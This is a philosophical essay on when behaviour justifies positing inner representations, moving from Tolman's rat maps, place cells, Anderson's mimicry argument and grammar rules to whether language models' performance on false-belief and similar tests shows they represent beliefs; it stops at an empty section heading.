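Many behaviourists of the 1940s thought that a rat learns a maze by forming links between stimuli and responses. In their view, each time the rat finds food after turning left at a certain corner, the link between seeing that corner and turning left becomes stronger. Edward Tolman, a behaviourist at Berkeley, thought this was too simple. In "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men" (1948), he proposed that the rat's nervous system turns incoming signals into something like a map of routes and the relations between places, and that this map determines the response.

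The best-known evidence is an experiment that Tolman and two colleagues published in 1946. Rats first learned to cross a round arena and follow a single path, with several turns, to a food box. The experimenters then replaced this maze with one in which straight paths radiated from the arena. Some rats chose the path that pointed to where the food had been, although they had never run along it. A rat with a map could work out that direction, but one that had only learned a series of turns would have no reason to choose that path.

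During both training and testing, a visible light shone on the place where the food was, a detail that Delmore (2025) points out in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* and that many retellings omit. A rat could have learned that food was near the light and then taken the path towards it, without storing any distances or directions. The result is therefore weak evidence that the rats had a map.

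The light does not explain all the results Tolman discussed. In other experiments, rats explored a maze for days without any reward. When food appeared, they soon made as few errors as rats that had found food there from the start. They must therefore have learned something about the maze before any reward could strengthen their responses. But they might have learned much less than a map, perhaps only which corridor follows which.

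Delmore also doubts that Tolman meant a map inside the animal. Tolman regarded his theoretical terms as tools for predicting behaviour, and in 1959 he called notions of this kind "merely an aid to thinking". He also used maps to explain prejudice and aggression, which don't involve navigation. But he wrote that something like a field map "gets established in the rat's brain", which seems to describe something in the animal rather than a theorist's tool. Whatever Tolman intended, many later psychologists and philosophers have taken his experiments as evidence for a map in the rat's head.

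B. F. Skinner, the most famous behaviourist of the time, objected to this way of explaining behaviour. His book *Verbal Behavior* (1957) criticises explaining what people say by the ideas they express, when nobody can observe those ideas independently. "We evidently construct the ideas at will from the behavior to be explained," he wrote, in a passage that Aizawa quotes in *The Evidence for Representations*. The same complaint applies to maps. A psychologist can say that a rat has a good map if it takes a shortcut and a wrong map if it goes the wrong way, but the map explains neither result if the psychologist can redraw it after every trial.

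Skinner accepted that animals have inner processes. In 1974 he distinguished what scientists know about the inside of an organism from what they only infer, and he expected physiologists to discover how experience changes the organism. Nanay writes in *Entity realism about Mental Representations* that behaviourists expected to describe these inner processes without mentioning representations.

### Abduction and its limits

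Aizawa treats the step from behaviour to representations as abduction. Unlike many philosophers, he distinguishes abduction from inference to the best explanation, which also requires an account of how to choose between rival explanations. In Tolman's case, a map explains why rats chose the right path, so one can infer a map by abduction. But the light explains it too, and abduction alone provides no way to choose between the two explanations.

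Aizawa uses a case from physiology to argue that empiricists should not dismiss abduction altogether. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley won a Nobel Prize for explaining how nerve cells produce electrical impulses. They measured currents across the membrane of a squid's nerve fibre and inferred how the membrane lets ions through, long before anyone could record from a single ion channel. An empiricist who accepts this work cannot reject cognitive maps merely because they cannot be observed.

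One good abduction does not show that all abductions are good, and Aizawa leaves open what limits abduction from behaviour has. He thinks the answer cannot be a general aversion to unobservables. Skinner's complaint suggests a better answer, that a hypothesis deserves more confidence if it also predicts something other than the behaviour that prompted it. For example, if a rat has a map in its brain, the activity of some of its brain cells should depend on where the rat is.

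### Place cells

O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971), in *The hippocampus as a spatial map*, reported cells of this kind. They knew that rats with damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, do badly in mazes and fail to notice large changes in their surroundings. To find out what the hippocampus normally does, they fixed tiny electrodes to the skulls of 23 rats and recorded from 76 cells, or "units", while the animals moved freely on a platform measuring 24 by 36 centimetres. White curtains enclosed three sides of the platform, and the fourth was open to the laboratory.

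Eight of the 76 units fired only, or most strongly, when the rat was on a particular part of the platform and facing in a particular direction. Another 14 seemed to respond to arousal or attention, 21 to activities such as sniffing and walking, and two to what the animal expected. The experimenters found no consistent pattern in the remaining 31.

Even the eight cells did not simply signal a location. The clearest one fired only when the rat faced in one of two neighbouring directions while a hand held it firmly by the shoulders. It stopped responding when the experimenters turned off the lights, so it depended on vision, but they could not find any single object that triggered it. Rotating the platform, silencing machines and covering parts of the view mostly had no effect. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky suspected that each cell relied on several cues and could do without any one of them, but they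 said they had not proved this. O'Keefe and Conway (1978) later found some cells that kept firing in their usual place when any two of the four cues the experimenters controlled were present.

The recordings partly answer Skinner, because they provide evidence for a map without relying on how rats run mazes. Under Harding's conditions for representation, they show that the cells carry information about where the rat is, but not that the rat uses this information to find its way. Damage to the hippocampus does impair navigation, but it destroys much more than these cells. The 1971 experiment also did not test for misrepresentation, for example by checking whether a lost rat's cells fire for the place where it wrongly expects to be.

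A map must also encode how places relate to one another, and a few cells with preferred places are not enough to do that. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky suggested that the cells might be wired so that activity for one position, combined with a signal to move, activates the cells for the next position. This would let the rat anticipate what it is about to see. In 1971 this wiring was a hypothesis prompted by the recordings.

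The theory that grew out of this work differed slightly from Tolman's. In their 1978 book, O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel described Tolman's maps as good metaphors and, as Delmore notes, contrasted them with their own maps, which they placed in the brain. The recordings also don't make the sunburst experiment better evidence for maps. Even if rats do have maps, as many people concluded from that experiment, the light still explains their choice of path.

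### Anderson's mimicry argument

In the 1970s, psychologists agreed that people experience picturing things but argued about how the brain stores mental images. Some thought it stores something picture-like, with the parts of the image laid out in space. Others thought it stores abstract descriptions, called propositions, of the same kind it uses for the meanings of sentences.

Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard showed people tilted letters and asked whether each was normal or a mirror image. People took longer when the letter was further from upright, as though they were turning a picture of it in their heads. This was some of the most striking evidence for mental images, but it didn't prove that people had them.

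Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that no behavioural evidence could establish whether mental images are pictorial or propositional. To predict what someone will do, a theory must specify both a representation and the processes that operate on it, so an experiment always tests the two together. If a theorist changes the representation, a suitable change in the processes can keep every prediction the same.

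Suppose people see a two-by-two grid with only the bottom-left square filled, and have to say which square will be filled after two quarter turns clockwise. One model stores a picture as four numbers, with 1 for a filled square and 0 for an empty one, and moves every number one place clockwise at each step. Another stores a sentence, and each step changes "bottom-left" to "top-left", "top-left" to "top-right", "top-right" to "bottom-right", or "bottom-right" to "bottom-left".

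| Stage | Picture model (top row / bottom row) | Sentence model |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 00 / 10 | "The bottom-left square is filled" |
| After one step | 10 / 00 | "The top-left square is filled" |
| After two steps | 01 / 00 | "The top-right square is filled" |

Both models give the answer "top right". If each step takes 200 milliseconds, both give it after 400 milliseconds, and both take longer for larger turns. We therefore can't tell from the answers or the reaction times which model is right.

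Anderson proves the general point with three functions. Let E encode a stimulus S as an internal representation, let P transform that representation, and let D turn the result into a response. The response is then D(P(E(S))). Now let f be a function that translates each representation into one of a different kind, such as a picture into a sentence, and let f⁻¹ translate it back. A mimicking model can use these functions instead:

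- E′(S) = f(E(S))
- P′(x) = f(P(f⁻¹(x)))
- D′(x) = D(f⁻¹(x))

The mimic's response is D(f⁻¹(f(P(f⁻¹(f(E(S))))))). Each f⁻¹ cancels the f next to it, which leaves D(P(E(S))), the original model's response. The mimic also goes through a matching series of internal steps, so it produces the same reaction times if each step takes as long as the corresponding step in the original.

This recipe proves only that some mimicking process exists. It looks like cheating as a way to build models, because P′ translates the sentence back into a picture, rotates the picture and then describes the result, but there may be a simpler process. The sentence model in the table, for example, uses no picture. Similarly, Anderson describes a propositional model of the letter task that lists the strokes of an R and their angles to its axis. At each step the model slightly changes the angle of the axis. He considers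 it no more arbitrary to suppose that a number changes slowly than that a picture turns slowly.

This makes Anderson's rival theories harder to dismiss than the contrived rivals to the atomic theory. Devitt could compare the claim that matter only behaves as if it consisted of atoms with the hypothesis of a deceiving demon. But the theory that people store descriptions of letters is an ordinary scientific one, which some psychologists already held for other reasons.

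Anderson's result has limits, some of which he states himself. The mimicking representation has to preserve every distinction that the original makes. A model that stores only "one of the top squares is filled" cannot imitate the picture model, because no function can recover the missing information. Behavioural evidence can also rule out a combination of representation and process, along with every combination equivalent to it. According to Anderson, no model of either kind in 1978 came close to explaining all the known results on imagery, and he thought it more useful to build one that did than to keep arguing about pictures and propositions.

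Anderson also considered evidence from the brain. Observing pictures or propositions there would settle the matter, but he thought this unlikely. Damage to the right half of the brain tends to affect performance on spatial tasks, which some psychologists took as evidence for picture-like storage. Anderson pointed out that the right half might instead store propositions about what people see, or contain the processes used for spatial tasks.

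A single propositional format for everything is simpler, but several specialised formats may be more efficient. Programmers had added special formats for grids and strings of text to the language LISP because storing everything as lists made some computations very slow, and evolution might have favoured specialised formats for a similar reason. Anderson doubted that such considerations could show what the brain's formats are, even if they showed that it uses several.

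### Replies to Anderson

Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist and a leading critic of mental pictures, had said that psychologists should evaluate representations and processes together, but he rejected Anderson's conclusion because he thought behavioural evidence could constrain the process. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* explains that if two programs give the same outputs, the evidence favouring one over the other has to be indirect evidence about their intermediate states. Pylyshyn considered "relative complexity evidence" the main evidence of this sort.

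The idea is to compare how hard different inputs are for a system. A third model of the grid task could look up every answer in a table. It would answer correctly, but take as long for one quarter turn as for two. If people take longer for two, they are probably not using such a table.

This does not rule out Anderson's mimics, since they copy the original model step by step. To exclude them, Pylyshyn had to restrict what counts as a step. He argued that the mind's basic operations must be fixed, and in particular must not change with a person's beliefs and goals. Suppose people mentally rotate an object more slowly when they believe it is heavy. The speed then reflects what they know about heavy objects, not a fixed property of some inner screen. A theorist who assumes such a screen to explain the reaction times has chosen the wrong basic operation. In Pylyshyn's view, many models of the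 time had this flaw.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, argued that Anderson's theorem does not support the conclusions Anderson drew from it. One of the five fallacies he alleged is the assumption that an invertible function connects the corresponding states of rival theories. For example, a picture of a cat on a mat shows where on the mat the cat is, but the sentence "the cat is on the mat" does not. If people store only such sentences in one theory and complete pictures in its rival, no function can turn the sentences back into the pictures, and the two theories can predict different behaviour. Hayes-Roth also denied that a propositional theory deserves equal credit just because someone can make it fit data that supported an image theory.

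Anderson had an answer to the example of the cat, since a theorist can always add the cat's position to the description. But a theorist who keeps adding details because the picture theory needs them is no longer defending the original propositional theory. Anderson allowed that behaviour might identify a representation if psychologists could justify limits on the theories they consider, but he denied that anyone had yet done so. His theorem is therefore compatible with learning about representations from behaviour, provided that something other than the behaviour in question restricts the process. Without such a restriction, the theorem applies to any system, including neural networks with identical outputs.

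### Rules of grammar

Fluent speakers of a language follow grammatical rules that few of them could state. English speakers say "the keys to the cabinet are missing", making the verb agree with "keys" rather than the nearer noun, "cabinet". Noam Chomsky, who had attacked *Verbal Behavior* in a review, attributed this ability to unconscious knowledge of grammar. On a common interpretation of his view, speakers' minds represent the rules that linguists try to discover, and speakers use these representations when they talk and listen.

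Devitt disputes this in *Ignorance of Language* (2006), where he calls it the Representational Thesis. He argues that linguists' theories are mainly about sentences, and that we may learn little about how a system produces something from a theory of what it produces. His example is the dance by which a honeybee directs other bees to food. Karl von Frisch worked out the dance's rules. For example, its angle shows the direction of the food relative to the sun. Bees obey these rules, but we can't tell from the rules what goes on inside a bee, let alone that the bee represents them.

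A competent speaker's mental processes must produce sentences that fit the grammar, but Devitt argues that they can do so in several ways. A machine that sorts coins can illustrate this. The coins roll past a row of holes, each slightly larger than the last, and drop through the first one they fit.

- **Conforming to a rule:** the machine's results fit the rule "put coins of the same value together", although nothing in its workings depends on value.
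- **Embodying a rule:** the machine sorts by diameter, because that rule is built into the sizes of the holes.
- **Representing a rule:** a different machine might store an instruction such as "send coins under 20 millimetres to the left" and consult it for every coin.

All this sorting could look the same from outside. Speakers, likewise, might produce the right verb by consulting a represented rule, by a process that has the rule built in, or by a process that works on other principles and gives the same results. We cannot tell from competent speech which of these is happening. Also, a system that consults represented rules must apply them somehow, and if applying them always meant consulting further rules, it could never start. Some rules must therefore work without being represented, so it is not odd to suggest that grammatical rules do.

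Representing a rule is different from representing what the rule is about. The LSTM that Giulianelli and colleagues studied carried information about whether a subject was singular or plural and used it to choose a verb. This is evidence that the network represented grammatical number, but not that it also had a state representing the rule that verbs agree with their subjects. The rule could instead be embodied in how the network's weights pass information about number from one word to the next.

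Chomskyans reply that linguistics has to be about the mind, because the sounds of speech do not contain the structures that grammars describe. "Visiting relatives can be boring" may mean that relatives who visit can be boring or that going to see relatives can be boring. The sounds are the same, so the difference presumably comes from how speakers' minds organise them. Chomskyans also point to children, who learn to form questions such as "Is the man who is tall happy?" without trying simpler rules that would produce "Is the man who tall is happy?" They conclude that children's minds are prepared for rules that depend on sentence structure.

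These are good reasons to think that speakers' minds are sensitive to grammatical structure, but a mind that embodies the rules without representing them could be sensitive to it too. Some defenders of Chomsky accept this and say that Devitt has misunderstood the thesis. On their reading, when Chomsky says that a speaker represents a grammar, he means that the grammar describes a state of the speaker's mind or brain at an abstract level, not that the speaker has an inner text about the rules. If they are right, the two sides disagree less about what is in speakers' heads than about what linguistics studies. But these defenders give up the stronger claim that Devitt set out to refute.

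Chomsky also appealed to realism, arguing that if the best theory of some mental ability posits a certain representation, psychologists have no more reason to doubt it than physicists have to doubt a particle supported by comparable evidence. He did not count the possibility that someone might one day think of another theory as an objection. Devitt can agree with all of this. He is a realist about atoms, and his definition of realism covers only the essential unobservables of well-established theories. But he denies that represented rules are essential, because embodied rules could explain the same speech, and he thinks psychology has produced no significant evidence for represented rules.

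Devitt accepts that people can know about unobservables and asks whether the evidence supports represented grammars in particular. His rejection of them therefore doesn't make him a selective sceptic in Boyd's sense. Accepting scientific realism removes one general objection to positing inner representations, but a psychologist must still show that a particular representation exists.

### Observing representations in the brain

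Some philosophers think that neuroscience has made this inference unnecessary. Eric Thomson and Gualtiero Piccinini argued in 2018 that neuroscientists routinely observe representations, and that representations are therefore as real as neurons. Their examples include cells in the retina that respond to contrast or movement, cells in the motor cortex that fire before the hand moves in a certain direction, and cells in the prefrontal cortex that stay active after a stimulus has gone. Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, replies that these count as observations only in a sense that still involves inference.

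Drayson begins with brain scans. Functional magnetic resonance imaging detects changes in the oxygen content of blood, from which researchers infer neural activity. They compare scans from different tasks and average over many of them, so a bright patch shows how likely it is that activity differed, not how strong the activity was. Drayson thinks such images are good evidence, but she compares them to puddles, from which someone can tell that it has rained without having observed the rain.

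An electrode next to a single cell measures its electrical activity much more directly. Even here, Aizawa asks whether scientists infer the firing rate from what appears on their instruments. Drayson grants that they may observe neural activity this way, but not all neural activity represents something. Thomson and Piccinini say that a sensory signal is a representation if it carries information about an external state, if similar signals correspond systematically to similar states, and if the system uses the signals to guide behaviour. Drayson argues that applying these criteria means applying a theory of representation.

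Whether researchers say they have observed a representation depends partly on their criteria. Nanay requires that a representation be able to misrepresent, and he denies that the eye's light-sensitive cells can do this, although they carry plenty of information. A researcher who shares his view would have to ask whether the retinal cells in Thomson and Piccinini's example can be wrong about anything. More recordings of the same kind would not answer that, because the question is partly about what it would mean for a cell to be wrong.

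Drayson poses a dilemma for Thomson and Piccinini. If observing something includes inferring it from data with the help of a theory, neuroscientists may have observed representations, but scientific realists already accepted inferences like that. If observation excludes such inference, neuroscientists have observed only cells and their activity. Either way, observation provides no new reason to believe in representations independently of theories about them.

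### Manipulating representations

Another proposal, entity realism, relies on intervention instead of observation. Ian Hacking developed it after learning of an experiment in which physicists sprayed electrons onto a supercooled ball of niobium to change its charge. "So far as I'm concerned, if you can spray them, they are real," he wrote. Entity realists hold that if scientists can use an unobservable thing to produce effects, they can know it exists without believing any particular theory about it.

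Nanay applies this view to representations and sets two conditions for attributing them. Changes in the mental state must directly influence behaviour, and there must be no straightforward way to explain the behaviour through sensory processing without representations. For instance, botanists can explain by a simple mechanism why some flowers turn with the sun, so there is no reason to say that the flowers represent where the sun is.

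Nanay's main experimental example concerns two British brands of matches. A box of Swan Vestas is normally 25% larger than a box of Scottish Bluebell. When experimenters enlarged a Bluebell box to the size of a Swan box, people reached for it with a narrower grip than they used for a real Swan box. They evidently combined what they saw with what they remembered about the brand. Nanay concludes that a representation of the box's size controlled the grip.

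Nanay admits that an opponent might explain the effect as a learned response to the colours on the box, so he adds an everyday case. You look at a cup and close your eyes, and a friend tells you that she has moved it ten centimetres to the left. You can still pick it up fairly well. To do so, you have to combine a visual memory of where the cup was relative to your body with what your friend told you. Nanay cannot see how this would be possible without representations. He does not extend the conclusion to beliefs and desires, which he thinks need separate evidence.

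The case of the cup is persuasive, but it rests on an inference to the best explanation of behaviour. As Drayson points out, the experimenters in Nanay's examples change the size or position of an object and infer that a representation changed too. Hacking's physicists, by contrast, acted on the electrons themselves.

Thomson and Piccinini describe experiments that come closer to Hacking's standard. In one, monkeys watched moving dots and reported the direction with an eye movement. When researchers electrically stimulated clusters of brain cells that respond to movement in a particular direction, the monkeys reported that direction more often. In another, researchers removed tissue from an area of the motor cortex that is active during arm movements, and the monkeys became less skilled at reaching for food, in proportion to the amount removed.

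Drayson accepts that such experiments manipulate something real inside the animal. But someone who does not believe in neural representations can agree, and say that the researchers stimulated or removed cells. To be a representation, the cells' activity must have content, such as "movement to the left". Researchers can measure firing rates with instruments, but they need a theory to say what the firing is about. Drayson concludes that manipulation supports the existence of representations only by supporting theories that posit them.

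She seems to be right about this, but her conclusion undermines the experiments less than it may seem to. Researchers had labelled the monkeys' cells by the direction of movement that made them fire. Those labels correctly predicted which way stimulating the cells would shift the monkeys' reports, although the stimulation did not change the dots they were watching. A purely physiological description can account for the result, but it has to include the facts that these cells normally fire when something moves in a particular direction and that their firing biases the monkey's eye movements accordingly. Giving that description comes close to saying that the cells carry information and that the monkey uses it.

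The 1971 recordings from the hippocampus were only partial evidence that rats use an internal map. They showed which places made certain cells fire, but the researchers did not stimulate those cells to see whether the rat would behave as though it were somewhere else.

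## Whether the argument about unobservables carries over to language models

Boyd and Devitt accuse some empiricists of a double standard for trusting abduction about observables but not about atoms. A similar charge may apply to people who attribute beliefs to one another and mental maps to rats, but nothing similar to a language model that behaves in the same way. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea to Alan Turing and quotes Stevan Harnad's version, in which someone writes to a pen pal for a lifetime without meeting them. The letters would leave no doubt that the pen pal had a mind, and Harnad thinks it would be arbitrary to deny this on learning that the pen pal was a machine.

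### The parallel argument

The argument has the following steps:

1. People attribute inner states to other people and to animals because of how they behave.
2. They often have good reason to do so.
3. Some language models behave in similar ways.
4. Similar behaviour is equally good evidence in both cases, unless some difference between the cases makes it weaker evidence about language models.
5. A sceptic may appeal to such a difference only if it does not also undermine the accepted attributions to people and animals.
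6. No difference meets this condition.
7. So people have equally good reason to attribute similar inner states to these language models.

This argument takes only its form from the debate about atoms. Boyd's and Devitt's opponents distinguish observables from unobservables, but a belief is no easier to observe in a person than in a network. Someone can therefore be a realist about atoms and about rats' maps and still doubt that language models have similar representations.

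Step 1 leaves out some of the evidence. Researchers have recorded from rats' brains as well as watching rats in mazes, and people know that other people have brains like their own. Step 2 is true of ordinary beliefs, but some well-known inferences from behaviour are weak even for animals, such as the inference from Tolman's sunburst maze that rats have a mental map. Treating models and animals alike would then mean rejecting the same inference for both.

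Whether step 3 is true depends on which behaviour one looks at. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes two opposite reactions to the uneven abilities of neural networks: asking how a network could do so well without understanding, and asking how it could fail so badly if it understood anything.

Devitt's strategy helps with steps 4 and 5. The counterpart of his evil demon is the hypothesis that other people are automata with no beliefs. If people reject this hypothesis because beliefs best explain what others do, the same reasoning could support attributing beliefs to a language model. But someone might instead argue by analogy that because they have a human brain and beliefs, other people with human brains have beliefs too. This argument doesn't support attributing beliefs to a language model, so a sceptic about such beliefs can rely on it to accept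 that other people have beliefs. The less an animal's brain resembles ours, the less the argument supports attributing beliefs to it.

### Readable activations and shared biology

Nineteenth-century chemists could not observe atoms, but anyone with a model's weights can read every activation exactly and repeat the computation at will. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, point out that this access is not enough for understanding, because a description of every small part may not show how the computation is organised. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare researchers to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will, but say that researchers still have to posit features, as physicists posited subatomic particles.

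Researchers can read a language model's activations, but they have to infer what information the activations carry and how the network uses it. An activation of 0.7, for example, has no label linking it to Paris. Reading the activations gives researchers a second source of evidence without weakening the behavioural evidence, so someone who distrusts an inference from behaviour can ask them to check it against the activations.

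Biology is a better reason for treating people and models differently. Human brains develop similarly, so if most people solve a puzzle in a certain way, a stranger who solves it probably does too. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, argue that psychological tests depend on such background knowledge. For example, psychologists have independent reasons to think that people have a specific ability to reason about other minds, including how early that ability appears in childhood. A test that is valid for people may therefore not be valid for a language model.

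Grzankowski and colleagues reply that having skin or a circulatory system seems irrelevant, in principle, to having a mind. Even if they are right, biology can still be relevant as evidence. Something without a human brain might track what others believe, but knowing that something has a human brain gives us good reason to expect that ability before we test for it.

### False-belief tests

A false-belief test checks whether someone can track what another person wrongly believes. In a story from *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Sean puts a book in a box and leaves the room, and Anna moves it to a basket while he is away. When he returns, he should look for the book in the box. In another version he watches Anna move it, so he should look in the basket.

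Trott and colleagues gave such stories to a version of GPT-3, then one of the most capable language models. They compared the probabilities it assigned to "box" and "basket" after unfinished sentences such as "Sean goes to get the book from the". They wrote 12 new stories, each in 16 versions. Every version mentioned both places equally often. They also varied which place came first and which came last, so the model could not succeed just by choosing the last place mentioned.

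GPT-3 favoured the right place 74.5% of the time, and people chose it 82.7% of the time. The human figure excludes nearly half of the 1,156 participants, mostly for failing attention checks. Excluding only the answers that named neither place would have lowered the human figure to 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's. Trott and colleagues consider the higher figure a better estimate of what attentive people can do. The smallest versions of GPT-3 did no better than chance.

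The model also seems to have learned a shallow cue. It leaned towards the original place after "Sean thinks the book is in the" and towards the book's actual place after "Sean goes to get the book from the". Trott and colleagues suggest that "thinks" tends to be used for false beliefs in ordinary text. But this cue cannot explain the whole result, because with either wording the probabilities shifted in the right direction depending on whether Sean had seen the book move.

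Trott and colleagues describe several ways to interpret a language model's success on false-belief tests, without endorsing any. On the "duck test" view, anything that behaves enough like a duck probably is one. Psychologists have taken success on these tests as evidence that infants and apes represent beliefs, so on this view the same success should count equally for a model.

The opposite view, "axiomatic rejection", holds that language models cannot represent beliefs because of what they are, for example because they have no body or social life, so if a model passes a test, the test must be faulty. No behaviour could then count as evidence that a model represents beliefs. This view also violates step 5, because a faulty test is no evidence about infants or apes either.

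The psychologist Tomer Ullman takes a position in between: the tests can be valid for people even if models pass them without representing beliefs. He argues that people have long judged intelligence partly by the process behind the behaviour. This position is consistent with step 5, but it relies on having a reason to think that models use a different process.

### How training on human text weakens the evidence

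Training provides such a reason. Language models learn to predict what people write, and people who write stories keep track of what their characters believe. A model might therefore continue a story correctly either because it represents Sean's belief or because it has learned patterns from many similar stories. Young children who pass the test have not read thousands of stories about moved objects.

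Bayes' theorem shows how much this matters. The odds of a hypothesis after a test equal its odds before the test multiplied by a ratio, which is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. All the numbers in the table are invented. The hypothesis is that the child or model represents what characters believe, and the only rival is that it relies on familiar patterns. Before any test, the hypothesis has a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4.

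| Result | Probability if it represents beliefs | Probability if it relies on patterns | Ratio | Probability afterwards that it represents beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A child passes a standard test | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 69% |
| A language model passes a standard test | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| The model then passes an unfamiliar test | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 75% |
| The model instead fails the unfamiliar test | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 8% |

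Passing the same test raises the probability of representing beliefs to 69% for the child but only to 27% for the model, because a model trained on human text would often pass without representing beliefs. The model's success would be no evidence only if it were equally likely to pass whether or not it represented beliefs. An unfamiliar test is much more informative because patterns from old stories are less likely to give the right answer.

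The example gives the child and the model the same starting probability. Shared biology would justify a higher one for the child, but training may also justify a higher one for the model, since Grzankowski and colleagues think it plausible that models come to represent aspects of human psychology while learning to predict text. If the model started at 40% instead of 20%, passing the standard test would raise the probability to 50%.

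Step 6 is therefore false. Training and biology can each make the same behaviour weaker evidence about a model than about a person, without casting doubt on other people's beliefs, but neither justifies ignoring how models behave.

Later tests showed why unfamiliar stories matter. As Millière and Buckner report, Michal Kosinski found in 2023 that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on classic false-belief tests. Ullman then made small changes to the stories, and performance fell sharply. If the box and the basket are made of glass, for instance, Sean can see the book as soon as he returns, and anyone who merely follows the usual pattern will give the wrong answer.

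Millière and Buckner have little doubt that GPT-3's training data included false-belief tests. Trott and colleagues wrote new stories to avoid this problem, but they reused an old plot. Grzankowski and colleagues note that changing only the characters' names may not make a test new enough, and that nobody has a clear standard for how new a test must be.

These studies used models from 2022 and 2023, which were much weaker than today's, so the failures reveal little about current models. But a current model's success on Ullman's stories would be weaker evidence than success in 2023, because the published stories may be in its training data.

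### The dispute over apes

Psychologists have a similar disagreement about great apes, some of which behave as though they track what others see or believe. Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli object that an ape could produce the same behaviour by responding to what it observes, without representing anyone's mental states. It might learn, for example, that a rival facing the food usually takes it. Cecilia Heyes suggests that general-purpose, low-level processes may be enough to produce the behaviour, and calls this "submentalizing".

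One experiment can hardly settle the matter. As Marta Halina points out, even an animal that represents mental states has to infer them from what it observes. She recommends a range of experiments in which the observable cues differ. For example, an ape might watch another animal that cannot see some food because its eyes are closed, a barrier is in the way or its head is turned. If the ape treats all these situations alike, this is evidence that it represents what they have in common, which is that the other animal cannot see the food.

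Trott and colleagues recommend the same approach for language models. It probably works less well there, because a model's training text describes closed eyes, barriers and turned heads, and what people fail to see in each case. The situations therefore have to be unfamiliar as well as varied.

### Rivals that tests can rule out

Memorised patterns and shallow rules of thumb are common alternatives to internal representations as explanations of a language model's behaviour. Unlike the contrived alternatives to atomic theory, these are ordinary hypotheses that are sometimes true, so researchers cannot dismiss them on principle, but they can test them.

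Memorisation is a serious possibility for neural networks. Freeborn describes a 2017 experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues in which networks learned randomly assigned labels perfectly, although such labels contain no pattern. The same kind of network also did well on new examples when the labels were real. A high score on training examples could therefore come from either memorisation or a more general method.

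The extreme form of memorisation is a look-up table, which stores an answer for each input. A multiplication table that ends at 12 × 12 contains no answer to 13 × 12. A table with an answer to every possible prompt would behave exactly like a model that used representations, but no model could contain one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of 20 tokens, while the largest models have perhaps trillions of weights. Any table that a model could contain would therefore have gaps, which new prompts can expose.

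In *Representation in Large Language Models*, Yetman (2024) argues that representations are key to explaining robust, systematic and flexible performance, especially on tasks for which the model has received no examples. In a longer paper of the same name, Yetman (2025) gives conditions for representation much like Harding's Information and Use, and adds that using the information must enable robust behaviour.

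Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances do not disrupt it. For example, a squirrel may reach a bird feeder from many starting points and around various obstacles. If it represents its goal and the space around it, one explanation covers all these cases, whereas a description of its nerves and muscles would differ for each route.

Yetman uses an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick as evidence that models do not always rely on look-up tables. Patel and Pavlick gave a language model 60 examples that paired numerical colour codes with names, then asked it to name codes from another part of the colour spectrum. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time. They also shifted all the pairings systematically, so that each code had an unfamiliar name but the relations between the colours stayed the same, and the model scored 36%. When they shuffled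 the pairings at random, which destroyed these relations, it scored only 13%.

A memorised list of codes and names cannot explain why the model did as well with the shifted pairings as with the normal ones. The model was evidently sensitive to how the colours relate to each other. But it was wrong about two-thirds of the time, and the scores do not show what it computed.

A shallow rule of thumb is harder to exclude than a table, because it also works on new examples. BERT, an older language model, did well on standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another. In 2019 Tom McCoy and colleagues showed that it often relied on whether the second sentence used only words from the first. This rule fails for "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" and "The judge thanked the lawyer". To expose a rule like this, testers have to think of it and choose examples that it gets wrong. Yetman adds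 that robustness depends on the task, since BERT's rule worked reliably on the usual kind of test.

### Competence and performance

Chomsky distinguished between competence, the underlying knowledge that explains an ability, and performance, what someone actually does. Yetman argues that neither determines the other and that "there is no such thing as a diagnostic behavior." He concludes that benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions used to compare models, cannot by themselves settle whether a model has representations.

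In his example, Maha is driving home from work when her partner asks her to pick up their children from school, a trip she has never made from work. If she arrives home with the children, she may have used a map on her phone or in her head. But she may also have tried every possible route, or followed a rule such as taking every second right turn. If she arrives without them, she may still have a map, because it could be slightly wrong or roadworks could have blocked every way to the school.

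More behavioural evidence would narrow the possibilities. If Maha reached the school within ten minutes, she probably did not try every route. If she also found her way from three other places, she is unlikely to have been following a fixed rule about right turns. Yetman is right that none of this would prove she had a map, but behaviour can make one explanation much more probable than another, and his own case against look-up tables relies on this.

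The distinction also matters for interpreting failures. Language models have had difficulty counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model may receive this word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", so it has no direct access to the letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a limitation of perception and do not take the failure as evidence that models cannot count.

Another of their examples is an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of his injured son, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the story said that the mother had died. People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Nobody concludes that these people cannot reason. The models' mistake likewise shows that they gave a familiar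 answer to an altered question, but not that they never reason.

A pattern of failures is stronger evidence. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on every other tutor's. Memorisation explains this better than knowledge of arithmetic does. They accept that such failures should lower confidence that a model has an ability, unless something else explains them equally well.

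Explanations that appeal to hidden competence need independent support, because, as Millière and Buckner warn, people may invent performance limitations to protect a favoured theory. If a model miscounts the letters in "strawberry", for example, a tester could write the word with spaces between the letters. A correct count would then support the explanation based on tokens.

### The success argument applied to networks

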